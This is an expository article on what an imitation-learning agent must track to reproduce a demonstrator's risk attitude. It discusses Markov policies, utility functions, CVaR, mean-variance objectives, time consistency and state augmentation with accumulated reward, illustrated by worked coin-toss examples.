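# What an imitator must remember to reproduce a human's risk attitude

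## What does it mean to copy someone's attitude to risk?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the imitator learns to act by observing a demonstrator, a person or program that is already good at the task. Many papers call the demonstrator the "expert". The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) stresses that the aim is to replicate the demonstrator's behaviour, and generally not to improve on it.

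An attitude to risk is part of the behaviour an imitator copies. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant. Both think they have about a one-half chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, and both know the mediocre one will certainly have room. Only one of them takes the chance. They agree on the values and the odds, so their choices differ because of their attitudes to risk.

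With a single choice like this, an imitator can watch what the person picks. Sequences are harder, because what happened earlier may matter. In an example adapted from *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), a coin toss leaves a person with either nothing or 1,000 euros. Whichever way the coin falls, the person then gets the same choice between a sure 50 euros and a second fair toss that pays 150 euros or nothing. Many people would take the 50 euros if they had nothing and gamble if they had 1,000. Lazzati and Metelli offer this as an intuition, and how far real people behave this way is a separate question. An imitator that sees only the offer cannot tell the two cases apart.

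### The game as a decision process

The standard model for such situations is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), rewards, and a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode. The game above has a horizon of two. At the first step the person receives 0 or 1,000 at random, without making a decision, and the process moves to a state called *offer*. At the second step the person picks *safe* or *risky*, collects the reward, and the episode ends. The return is the sum of the rewards, discounted in some versions of the model. Because the rewards depend partly on chance, any way of playing produces a return distribution, which is the set of possible returns with their probabilities.

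A rule for choosing actions is a policy. A Markov policy picks an action, possibly at random, from the current state and time step alone. A history-dependent policy may also use earlier states, actions and rewards. In *offer*, a Markov policy has exactly one number to set, the probability of gambling, and that number has to serve for the empty wallet and the full one alike. Four policies for the game look like this:

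| Policy | Possible returns in euros (probability) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 (1/2), 1,050 (1/2) | 550 |
| Always risky | 0, 150, 1,000, 1,150 (1/4 each) | 575 |
| Gamble with probability one half | 0, 150, 1,000, 1,150 (1/8 each); 50, 1,050 (1/4 each) | 562.50 |
| Safe with 0, risky with 1,000 | 50 (1/2), 1,000 (1/4), 1,150 (1/4) | 562.50 |

Only the last of these is history-dependent.

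The person's policy is history-dependent only given this choice of states. If we split *offer* into "offer with 0" and "offer with 1,000", the same person follows a Markov policy. Whether a policy is Markov always depends on what counts as the state. The state is usually required to include everything about the past that is relevant to what the environment will do next. Plain *offer* meets that requirement, since the odds and prizes of the second toss don't depend on how much money the player has. A state can therefore describe the game completely and still leave out what the player is responding to. Lazzati and Metelli mention adding the sum of past rewards, called the accumulated reward, to the state, which makes such a person's policy Markov again. A state combined with a summary of the past is called an augmented state.

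People's actions also depend on the past for reasons unrelated to risk. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, examined human demonstrations of a robot opening a drawer. The demonstrators paused for several steps at the handle before pulling, while the scene stayed essentially the same. A rule based only on the current scene can't track how long the pause has lasted, so it can only mix "wait" and "move" in some proportion. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls human demonstrators inevitably non-Markovian, because they draw on earlier observations and unrecorded preferences even when they try not to. That is probably right, but it doesn't identify what to record, whereas in the wallet example the imitator is missing only a sum of money.

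### Ways to write down a risk attitude

The most common way to represent an attitude to risk is a utility function $U$. The agent maximises the expected value of $U(G)$, where $G$ is the return of the whole episode, and its attitude depends on the curvature of $U$. If $U$ is linear, only the mean counts and the agent is risk-neutral. A concave $U$ (one that flattens out as the return grows) makes the agent risk-averse, meaning willing to give up some average return for less spread. A convex $U$ does the opposite. For example, an even chance of 100 euros or nothing is as good as a sure 25 euros under $U(g)=\sqrt{g}$, since both have an expected utility of 5. It is as good as a sure 50 euros under a linear $U$, and about 71 under $U(g)=g^2$. Much of the control literature reverses the roles of concave and convex functions. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) counts costs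 instead of rewards, so there a convex function means risk aversion.

Expected utility doesn't fit everybody. Clatterbuck and colleagues go through the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a sure million dollars to a bet with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. With amounts in millions, the first preference requires

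$$0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) + 0.01\,U(0),$$

and the second requires exactly the reverse inequality. No utility function of money can deliver both. Lazzati and Metelli nevertheless put the demonstrator's attitude into the curvature of $U$, which buys a lot of tractability at the price of misdescribing people who choose in this way.

A second option is to penalise spread by maximising the mean return minus some multiple $\lambda$ of its variance. This is easy to explain, but it penalises surprise gains as much as surprise losses. With $\lambda=1$, getting nothing for certain scores 0, while an even chance of 10 euros or nothing scores $5-25=-20$, so the criterion ranks the gamble lower even though it carries no risk of a loss.

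Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. At level $\alpha$ it is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. Suppose the return is 0 with probability 0.1, 50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.5, for a mean of 70. The worst 20% of cases consist of the whole 10% that return 0 and another 10% taken from those that return 50, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2} = \frac{0.1\times 0 + 0.1\times 50}{0.2} = 25.$$

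At level 0.5 the same calculation gives 40, and at level 1 CVaR is just the mean. If the top prize increases from 100 to 1,000, the mean rises to 520, but the CVaR at level 0.2 stays at 25. An agent that maximises CVaR at that level is therefore indifferent to how good the good outcomes are.

All of these criteria are static when the agent applies them once, to the return of the whole episode. A nested objective applies a risk measure at every step, to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. For example, suppose a person faces two fair coin tosses, each paying 100 euros or nothing. The total is 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its static CVaR at level 0.5 is 50. The nested CVaR is 0, because the worst half of the second toss is worth 0, so after the first toss the person holds either 100 or nothing, and the worst half of that is also 0. A single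 draw with the same three totals and probabilities would score 50 under either method. The nested value therefore depends on when the uncertainty resolves as well as on the return distribution. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the nested value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive.

Nesting provides time consistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is still optimal given the history so far. According to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), nested measures keep earlier and later evaluations consistent and suit step-by-step computation, but are typically hard to interpret. Nested and non-nested objectives differ outside one special family, which corresponds to exponential utility.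 *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) points out this difference for traders, whose nested objective changes in value with how often they rebalance.

Whether a person's risk attitude is static or nested affects what an imitator needs to know. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises CVaR by exactly that sum. If a person applies CVaR afresh at the second toss, the same 1,000 euros therefore appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. That person would treat the offer the same way with a full or an empty wallet, so an imitator wouldn't need to know about the wallet. Someone whose choice changes with the wallet must be evaluating something closer to the total. Real clients may hold both attitudes at once. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investor who is averse to risk both in each short-term investment and in the final retirement sum, and whose adviser can't always honour both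 preferences.

### How an imitator learns

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as labelled examples for supervised learning. Each moment of a recording pairs the imitator's input with the demonstrator's action. In the simplest case, which Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues write out, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ over all recorded observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$. The method needs no reward function or model of the environment, but it depends completely on the input. If the recordings leave out the wallet, half of them show *offer* labelled "safe" and the other half show *offer* labelled "risky", so the best fit chooses each with probability 1/2.

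Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a demonstrator was trying to achieve from their behaviour. Classically, an algorithm finds a reward function that explains the behaviour, and a planner can then compute actions from it, even for situations the demonstrator never met. Most such methods assume that the demonstrator maximises the mean return, so the reward has to account for any caution, as though the person had peculiar tastes. Lazzati and Metelli instead use a reward $r$ to describe the task and a separate utility $U$ to describe the attitude to risk. In their model, the demonstrator's policy maximises the expected value of $U(\sum_h r_h)$, where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. One can then try to learn $U$ with $r$ known, $r$ with $U$ known, or both together. They work on the first of these problems.

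Much of the theory relies on the occupancy measure, the probability of each state-action pair at each time step under a policy. The expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure also matches the demonstrator's mean return, whatever the reward function. For any history-dependent policy, there is a Markov policy with the same occupancy measure, so an imitator can match the mean without remembering the past. But the two policies can carry different risks, as the table above shows. The person whose choice depends on the wallet takes *risky* in *offer* half of the time, as does the policy that gambles with probability one half. Both have the same occupancy measure and a mean return of 562.50, but the person never ends the game with nothing, while the policy that gambles at random does so one time in eight.

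### Three things that "copying" can mean

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish AI agents that serve as proxies, which should replicate their users' risk attitudes, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes the developers set or tightly constrain. "Replicate" can mean at least three different things, so it is not obvious what a proxy must do to succeed.

One meaning is that the imitator takes each action with the same probability as the demonstrator, in every situation and after every history. If the environment is the same, everything else then matches too, including the return distribution. But this is more than copying a risk attitude requires, because the imitator must also copy quirks unrelated to risk. For example, if the 1,000 euros arrive in cash half of the time and by bank transfer the other half, and the person gambles only after cash, the imitator must do the same.

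Copying someone's attitude to risk can also mean producing the same return distribution in the same task. An imitator that tosses a coin whenever the wallet holds 1,000 euros reproduces the cash-or-transfer person's return distribution exactly, but gets about half of those individual choices wrong. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines imitating a risk attitude this way. Earlier work had asked the imitator to match the mean and the CVaR at one chosen level, which Lazzati and Metelli regard as only a small part of the attitude. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The sure 50 euros and the toss for 150 are 75 euros apart by this measure, although their means differ by only 25. If two return distributions lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, their means differ by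 at most $\epsilon$ and their CVaRs at level $\alpha$ by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$.

This is a sensible target, but a return distribution depends on the available options as well as the person choosing among them. Lazzati and Metelli's own work on utilities shows that in the extreme case, where the environment involves no chance, the utility function doesn't affect which policies are optimal. A cautious person and a reckless one then play alike, and an imitator can match either perfectly without learning anything about risk.

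The hardest kind of copying is making the choices that the person would make in a new task. Suppose the wallet holds 400 euros. Someone who plays safe with 0 and gambles with 1,000 must switch somewhere in between, but the imitator can't learn where from recordings of the original game, however many it has. It needs something more general than a table of actions or returns, such as an estimate of the person's utility function.

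Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested a version of this with 267 American adults. Each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent, then chose in 13 new but similar pairs. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the written instructions. Guessing would get about half right. People whose choices showed Allais's pattern more often were harder to predict from either their choices or their instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to predict about as well as the written instructions did, so an agent can pick up some of a person's risk attitude from very little data, at least when the tasks are this similar. However, the lotteries were separate and at most one counted towards the bonus, so participants had no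 running total to react to.

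## When should a risky choice depend on what has already been won or lost?

Suppose the demonstrator in the wallet game maximises the expected utility of the final total. We can then calculate whether the best choice in *offer* depends on the wallet, and the answer varies with the utility function.

The first example is $U(g)=\sqrt{g}$. With an empty wallet, the sure 50 euros has a utility of $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$ and the second toss has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\sqrt{0}+\tfrac12\sqrt{150}\approx 6.12$, so the person should play safe. With 1,000 euros in the wallet, playing safe yields $\sqrt{1050}\approx 32.40$ and gambling yields $\tfrac12\sqrt{1000}+\tfrac12\sqrt{1150}\approx 32.77$, so the person should gamble. The two options tie at 6.25 euros, where $\sqrt{56.25}$ and $\tfrac12(\sqrt{6.25}+\sqrt{156.25})$ both equal 7.5, and anyone with more than that should gamble.

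Now take an exponential utility, $U(g)=-e^{-kg}$, where the rate $k$ sets the strength of the risk aversion. (The minus sign makes larger returns better.) At $k=0.01$ and with an empty wallet, playing safe has a utility of $-e^{-0.5}\approx -0.6065$ and gambling has $-\tfrac12(1+e^{-1.5})\approx -0.6116$, so the sure 50 wins narrowly. With 1,000 euros in the wallet, both numbers shrink by the same factor, $e^{-10}$, and the sure 50 wins again. The same thing happens for any wallet $w$ and any uncertain reward $X$ still to come:

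$$\mathbb{E}\left[-e^{-k(w+X)}\right] = e^{-kw}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-e^{-kX}\right].$$

The factor $e^{-kw}$ is positive and appears in the value of every option, so it cancels from every comparison. A person therefore gambles only if their rate is below about 0.0096, regardless of how much is in the wallet.

The table gives the sure payment, in euros, that a person would find exactly as good as the second toss. The safe option pays 50 euros, so the person gambles wherever the entry is above 50.

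| Already in the wallet | Linear utility | Square root | Exponential, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.00 | 37.50 | 49.17 |
| 6.25 | 75.00 | 50.00 | 49.17 |
| 100 | 75.00 | 66.56 | 49.17 |
| 1,000 | 75.00 | 73.69 | 49.17 |

### Why only linear and exponential utilities ignore the past

Under linear utility the wallet cancels too, because the same sum $w$ appears on both sides. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade showed in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that there are no other examples, in a sense that takes some setup to state.

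Marthe and colleagues study dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process. It works backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state before moving to the previous step. They consider an idealised version that stores, for every state, the full distribution of the return still to come. A functional is any rule that assigns a number to a return distribution, and in each state the procedure picks the action whose future return scores highest on a given functional. They call a functional Bellman optimizable if this procedure finds an optimal return distribution in every Markov decision process.

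Their theorem covers processes with a finite horizon and no discounting. The only Bellman optimizable functionals that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance are

$$C_k(G) = -\frac{1}{k}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-kG}\right]$$

for some real number $k$, where $k=0$ stands for the ordinary mean. (Any functional that ranks return distributions in the same order counts as the same one.) Continuity means that a small change in the return distribution produces only a small change in the score. $C_k$ is the sure amount that is exactly as good as $G$ under exponential utility, so it is the 49.17 in the table. A negative $k$ describes someone who seeks risk.

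The proof relies on two requirements. The backward procedure makes the choice in each state independently of the other states that chance might have produced. This works only if mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Marthe and colleagues call this the independence property, and people who choose in Allais's pattern violate it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a continuous functional with this property ranks distributions by the expected value of some function $f$. The procedure's choices also don't depend on the reward received so far, so the functional must have the translation property, which means that adding the same sum to every outcome never reverses the order.

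To see what the translation property does to $f$, let $\phi(h)$ be the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of $h$ or nothing. If the order survives any shift $x$, then

$$\tfrac12 f(x)+\tfrac12 f(x+h) = f\big(x+\phi(h)\big) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

Differentiating once with respect to $h$ and setting $h$ and $x$ to zero gives $\phi'(0)=\tfrac12$. Differentiating again and setting $h=0$ gives $\tfrac14 f''(x)=\phi''(0)\,f'(x)$, so $f''/f'$ is the same at every $x$. If this ratio is zero, $f$ is a straight line. Otherwise, $f$ is an exponential.

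*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) explains that economists measure risk aversion at a given level of wealth $x$ by $-f''(x)/f'(x)$, where $f$ is the utility function. This measure is always $k$ for the exponential utility, but for the square root it is $1/(2x)$, which falls as wealth grows, so already having 1,000 euros can change a risky choice.

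Half of the result is old. In 1972 Howard and Matheson published *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe as the work generally taken to have started the field. It introduced the backward recursion for exponential utility. In the notation above, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ is

$$Q_h(s,a) = C_k\big(R_h(s,a)\big) - \frac1k \ln \sum_{s'} p_h(s'\mid s,a)\, e^{-k \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a')},$$

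where $R_h$ is the immediate reward and $p_h$ gives the transition probabilities. Nothing in the formula refers to earlier rewards, so a Markov policy is optimal. Marthe and colleagues supplied the other half, that no other continuous criterion allows this. For an infinite horizon without discounting, Zhang (2016), in *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility*, proved that history-dependent policies can't do better than deterministic Markov ones under exponential utility, provided that costs are never negative.

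The theorem concerns a method of computation and doesn't by itself show that memory is necessary. Marthe and colleagues prove the translation property necessary with an example in which the earlier reward is a fixed sum. The backward procedure picks the wrong action there, but the right action is the same every time, so a Markov policy could take it. Memory becomes necessary when the earlier reward varies and some amounts favour one action while others favour another, as in the wallet game with square-root utility. One can build such a game for every continuous, increasing utility that is neither linear nor exponential, but not every task is such a game.

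Storing the whole distribution of future returns, as distributional reinforcement learning does, doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect description of future returns doesn't include what has already been won or lost.

### Discounting adds a clock

Discounting weakens the exponential case slightly. Suppose a reward that arrives $i$ steps after the start counts for $\beta^i$ of its face value, with $\beta$ below 1. After $t$ steps the agent has collected a discounted sum $w$, and the rest of the episode adds $\beta^t X$, where $X$ is the future return discounted to the present step. The expected utility is

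$$-e^{-kw}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-k\beta^t X}\right].$$

The past reward cancels as before, but the agent now treats $X$ as someone with rate $k\beta^t$ would. The same gamble affects the total less the later it comes, so the agent becomes less cautious over time. The best policy is still Markov, because a Markov policy may use the time step, but it need not be stationary, that is, apply the same rule at every step.

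Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, give an example with an endless series of lotteries, one every two steps, each with a prize of 7. Before each lottery the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of the prize, enter free with a 50% chance, or receive 1 and enter with a 20% chance. With $k=1$ and $\beta=0.95$, the best plan is to take the money for the first four lotteries and pay for the better odds in all later ones. By the fifth lottery the effective rate has dropped from 1 to about 0.66. This plan is worth the same as a sure 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy.

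Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy settles on a fixed rule after a finite number of steps. This rule maximises the mean discounted return from then on and, among rules that tie on the mean, favours lower variance. An imitator of such a person would need to know the time, at least early on, but could ignore the winnings.

### Targets, variance and CVaR

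Someone who only wants to reach a target also maximises expected utility, with a utility of 1 at or above the target and 0 below it. Suppose the target is 150 euros and the first toss leaves either 0 or 100 in the wallet. With 0, the safe 50 falls short, while the gamble reaches the target half of the time. With 100, the safe 50 reaches it for certain and the gamble only half of the time. The best policy therefore gambles with 0 and plays safe with 100, the opposite of the best policy under the square-root utility. It succeeds in 75% of episodes, whereas every Markov policy succeeds in exactly 50%, however it mixes the two actions.

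An agent can maximize any objective of the form $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$ knowing only the current state, the time and the accumulated reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) recall this standard result in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* before turning to variance. In their two-step example, the aim is the highest mean return with zero variance. At the first step, an agent can stop with nothing, or continue and receive 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it continues, it then chooses whether to add 0 or 1 to the total. An agent that remembers the first reward can add 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so it always ends with exactly 1. Under a Markov policy, the second choice can't depend on the first reward, so continuing always leaves some variance and the agent can meet the constraint only by stopping at once with nothing.

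This example also shows an odd feature of variance, since the agent turns down a free 1 after a lucky first step. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may even seek losses to stay close to its average.

The need for memory has a simple explanation when the agent maximises the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. For any number $m$, the average of $(G-m)^2$ equals the variance plus $(\mathbb{E}[G]-m)^2$, so it is smallest when $m$ is the mean. Therefore

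$$\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_m\; \mathbb{E}\left[G-\lambda(G-m)^2\right].$$

Once $m$ is fixed, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected utility with a quadratic $U$. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, call $m$ the pseudo mean and use this rewriting to prove that a deterministic policy based on state, time and accumulated reward is optimal. The quadratic peaks at $m+1/(2\lambda)$ and falls beyond that, which explains why the money is refused.

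A limit on the variance can also require randomisation. In another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, an agent chooses between a sure 0 and a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed one half. Always taking the risky reward would break the limit, but the agent can take it with a small probability. They prove that a policy using only the state, time, accumulated reward and a source of randomness can achieve any combination of mean and variance that a history-dependent policy can. Finding the best such policy is still NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

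CVaR has the same structure as the variance penalty, with a threshold $\eta$ in place of $m$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\eta\; \left\{\eta-\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\right]\right\}.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the agent minimises its average shortfall below the threshold and gains nothing by exceeding it. Its choice therefore depends on how far the accumulated reward is from $\eta$. In the discounted, infinite-horizon setting, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that an optimal policy can depend only on the current state, the discounted reward so far minus the best $\eta$, and the current discount factor $\beta^t$. Their result covers a family of static objectives that includes CVaR and exponential utility, though for exponential utility the policy does not need the reward term.

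### Plans that stop looking optimal

In the two-step variance example, let the agent maximise the mean minus four times the variance. The best plan always ends with exactly 1 and scores 1. But if the first reward is 1 and the agent then applies the same objective only to what remains, it chooses between adding a sure 1 and a sure 0. Neither has any variance, so it takes the sure 1 and abandons its plan. If it always does this, it ends with 1 or 2 equally often, for a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. By the original standard, that scores only 0.5.

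This is time inconsistency, and it arises here because the agent recomputes the benchmark $m$. At the start, $m$ was 1 for the whole episode, and turning down the extra money kept the lucky branch in line with the unlucky one. Midway, the unlucky branch is no longer possible, so the agent no longer has that reason to turn down the money. Static CVaR has the same problem, because recalculating it midway can give a new $\eta$.

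Needing memory is different from being time inconsistent. A person with square-root utility needs to know how much money they have, but has no benchmark to revise. As long as they keep counting all of it, their later judgement agrees with their original plan. They would change their mind only if they started counting from zero again, and would then take the safe 50 even with 1,000 euros in hand.

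An imitator that knows the demonstrator's objective may therefore still not know whether it must remember past rewards. Two people might both maximise the mean minus a multiple of the variance of their total reward. One follows the initial plan throughout, so their actions depend on the reward accumulated so far. The other recalculates the plan at every step. A past gain raises the mean of every option by the same amount and doesn't change the variance, so this person's actions depend only on the state and the time.

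Discounted exponential utility can be inconsistent in a different way. If the agent in the lottery series restarts its discounting after four lotteries, its effective rate returns to 1 and it takes the money for four more. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a recursion that Porteus published in 1975. The recursion keeps the agent's risk aversion constant from one stage to the next, which makes the objective nested.

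Nested objectives need no record of past rewards, as the previous section showed for CVaR. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that a stationary Markov policy is optimal for nested versions of all the risk measures in their family, which includes CVaR. They assume an infinite horizon, a discount factor below 1, bounded rewards, and rewards and transition probabilities that don't change over time. They also assume some continuity conditions, which hold automatically with finitely many states and actions.

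An example from Jaquette's 1976 work shows how the two kinds of objective differ. Every second step, an agent chooses between an even chance of 8 or nothing and a sure 1 with a 10% chance of a further 8. Either 8 arrives one step after the choice, and each step of delay halves its value. The even chance is worth more on average, at 2 against 1.4. With exponential utility at rate 1, the agent should take the sure 1 every time under the nested objective, but only the first time under the static objective. By the second choice, the effective rate under the static objective has fallen to one quarter, and the even chance is better from then on.

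Without discounting, static and nested objectives become equivalent for exponential utility but not for CVaR, as the two coin tosses in the previous section showed. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's remark that the objectives become equivalent without discounting is therefore too general.

### Tasks where the past makes no difference

Some tasks need no memory, whichever increasing utility function a person has. One example is any task without chance, where Lazzati and Metelli proved that the utility function has no effect on which policies are optimal. Each deterministic policy in such a task leads to a single return, and every increasing utility function ranks higher returns above lower ones. There is always a Markov policy that maximises the return, so that policy is optimal under all of these utility functions.

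Memory is also unnecessary when the state and time already reveal the accumulated reward, as when an investor's state includes current wealth or a game shows the player's score on the screen. The same is true when a task gives reward only at the end, because the accumulated reward is zero at every decision.

In other tasks one action is best at every level of accumulated reward. If the second toss paid 50 or 150 instead of nothing or 150, nobody who prefers more money would take the sure 50. For the choice to stay the same, the action only has to be best at the levels that occur. Suppose the first toss in the wallet game left 100 or 1,000 euros. A person with square-root utility would gamble in either case, since both amounts are above 6.25, and so would make the same choices as someone who is indifferent to risk. If the first toss had smaller stakes, their choice would again depend on the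 wallet.

### How much a Markov policy can lose

Lazzati and Metelli prove that in at least one task, the best Markov policy falls 0.5 short of the optimal expected utility. Each step in their model pays between 0 and 1, and utility ranges from 0 to $H$ over an episode of $H$ steps, so the loss is half the most a single step can pay. This is an existence result, so it doesn't indicate how large the loss is in a typical task.

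In the original wallet game, a person with square-root utility loses little by ignoring the wallet. The best policy that depends on the wallet has an expected utility of 19.92, equivalent to a sure 397 euros. The best Markov policy, which always takes the safe option, has an expected utility of 19.74, equivalent to a sure 390 euros. The difference is about 7 euros, a much smaller proportional loss than for the person who needs to reach 150.

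The benefit of remembering past rewards depends on whether the person's preferred action changes across the accumulated rewards that can occur in the same state at the same time, and on how much is at stake when it does. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that history-dependent policies can gain more the further the utility function is from linear. Curvature alone can't be the reason, because under an exponential utility, however curved, a policy that ignores past rewards loses nothing.

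## How does adding accumulated reward to the state make the problem solvable?

With most utility functions, backward dynamic programming on the original states can give the wrong answer, because the best action may depend on the accumulated reward. The standard remedy in operations research is to add the accumulated reward to the state and solve the larger problem by the same method. The economist David Kreps had the idea in 1977, for utilities that may depend on the whole history, and called the set of things worth remembering a "summary space". Bäuerle and Rieder worked it out for utilities of the total reward in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014).

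### A longer state and an ordinary problem

Each state of the augmented process is a pair $(s,y)$, where $s$ is a state of the original process and $y$ is the accumulated reward, which starts at zero. If the agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$ in the original process, the augmented process moves to $(s',\,y+r)$ with the same probability. The reward in the augmented process is zero until the episode ends, when it is $U(y)$. By then $y$ equals the return, so a policy's mean reward in the augmented process equals its expected utility in the original one, and the agent only has to maximise that mean.

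Let $V_h(s,y)$ be the highest expected utility that the agent can still achieve at step $h$ with $y$ already collected. In an episode of $H$ steps,

$$V_{H+1}(s,y)=U(y), \qquad V_h(s,y)=\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s',\,y+r)\mid s,a\right].$$

In the wallet game with square-root utility, the last decision now has two values, 7.07 for (*offer*, 0) and 32.77 for (*offer*, 1,000). The value at the start is their average, 19.92, which matches the optimum from the previous section.

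The resulting policy is optimal even among policies that remember the full history of states, actions and rewards. The proof is by backward induction. Suppose that from step $h+1$ onwards no policy, whatever it remembers, can achieve more than $V_{h+1}(s',y')$. This is true after the last step, when the utility is $U(y)$ and the agent has nothing left to decide. At step $h$ the agent takes some action $a$. The chances of each reward and next state depend only on $s$ and $a$, so the agent can expect at most the average of $V_{h+1}(s',y+r)$, which is at most $V_h(s,y)$. An agent that always takes the maximising action reaches this limit, and it needs to know only the state, the step and $y$ to choose that action.

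Bäuerle and Rieder assume that $U$ is continuous and increasing. They allow infinitely many states and actions, so they need further conditions to guarantee that a best action exists. With finitely many states and actions, the argument above doesn't depend on the shape of $U$, so it also covers a person who only wants to reach a target, and the quadratic utility implicit in the variance penalty.

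*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) gives the agent utility at each step instead of only at the end of the episode. When the agent has accumulated reward $y$ and receives a further $r$, it is credited with $U(y+r)-U(y)$. These amounts add up to $U(G)-U(0)$ over the episode, where $G$ is the total reward. Under square-root utility, 50 euros are worth 7.07 to a person with no money and 0.78 to a person with 1,000 euros. Any standard method for maximising a mean can use these per-step utilities, provided it has $y$ as an input.

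Sometimes the state already contains the accumulated reward, and whether an imitator needs it then depends on how the actions are recorded. Bäuerle and Rieder analyse a gambler who bets on a series of independent games and wins or loses the amount staked. If the chance of winning is 80% and utility is the square root of final capital, the best stake is always 15/17 of current capital, about 88%, however many games remain. Under exponential utility with rate 0.01, and with borrowing allowed, the best stake is always about 69 euros. If the recordings give stakes as fractions of capital, an imitator can copy the gambler with square-root utility without knowing the capital, but not the one with exponential utility. If they give stakes in euros, the imitator needs to know the capital only to copy the gambler with square-root utility.

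### CVaR and the threshold behind it

CVaR isn't the expected value of any single utility function, so the construction doesn't apply to it directly. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), got around this with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which is the maximisation over a threshold from the previous section. The agent wants the policy with the highest CVaR, so it has to maximise over policies as well as over the threshold, here called $b$, and it can do so in either order. Bäuerle and Ott put the threshold on the outside:

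$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_b\left\{b-\tfrac1\alpha\,\min_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(b-G,\,0)\right]\right\}.$$

Under any given policy, raising $b$ by one euro adds one euro to the first term and $P(G<b)/\alpha$ euros to the second, which is subtracted. The best $b$ is therefore the one at which the probability of a return below $b$ reaches $\alpha$. The returns below that $b$ are exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$, and subtracting their average shortfall from $b$ gives their average.

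Minimising the expected shortfall below a fixed $b$ is an expected-utility problem, and the augmented process solves it. What remains is a search over one number. (Bäuerle and Ott minimise costs, so their version penalises totals above the threshold, and their risk level is $1-\alpha$.)

For example, a fair coin gives the player 0 or 100 euros, and the player then chooses between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 110. The player maximises CVaR at level 0.75, the average of the worst three quarters of returns. The best threshold is always one of the six possible totals, so only those need checking.

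| Threshold $b$ | Best choice with 0 | Best choice with 100 | Expected shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | either | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | safe | either | 0 | 50.00 |
| 100 | either | either | 25 | 66.67 |
| 110 | gamble | safe | 27.5 | 73.33 |
| 150 | gamble | safe | 47.5 | 86.67 |
| 210 | gamble | gamble | 105 | 70.00 |

The best threshold is 150, and the best policy gambles when behind and plays safe when ahead. Its return is 0 with probability 1/4, 110 with probability 1/4, and 150 with probability 1/2, so the worst three quarters of outcomes average $(0+110+150)/3=86.67$.

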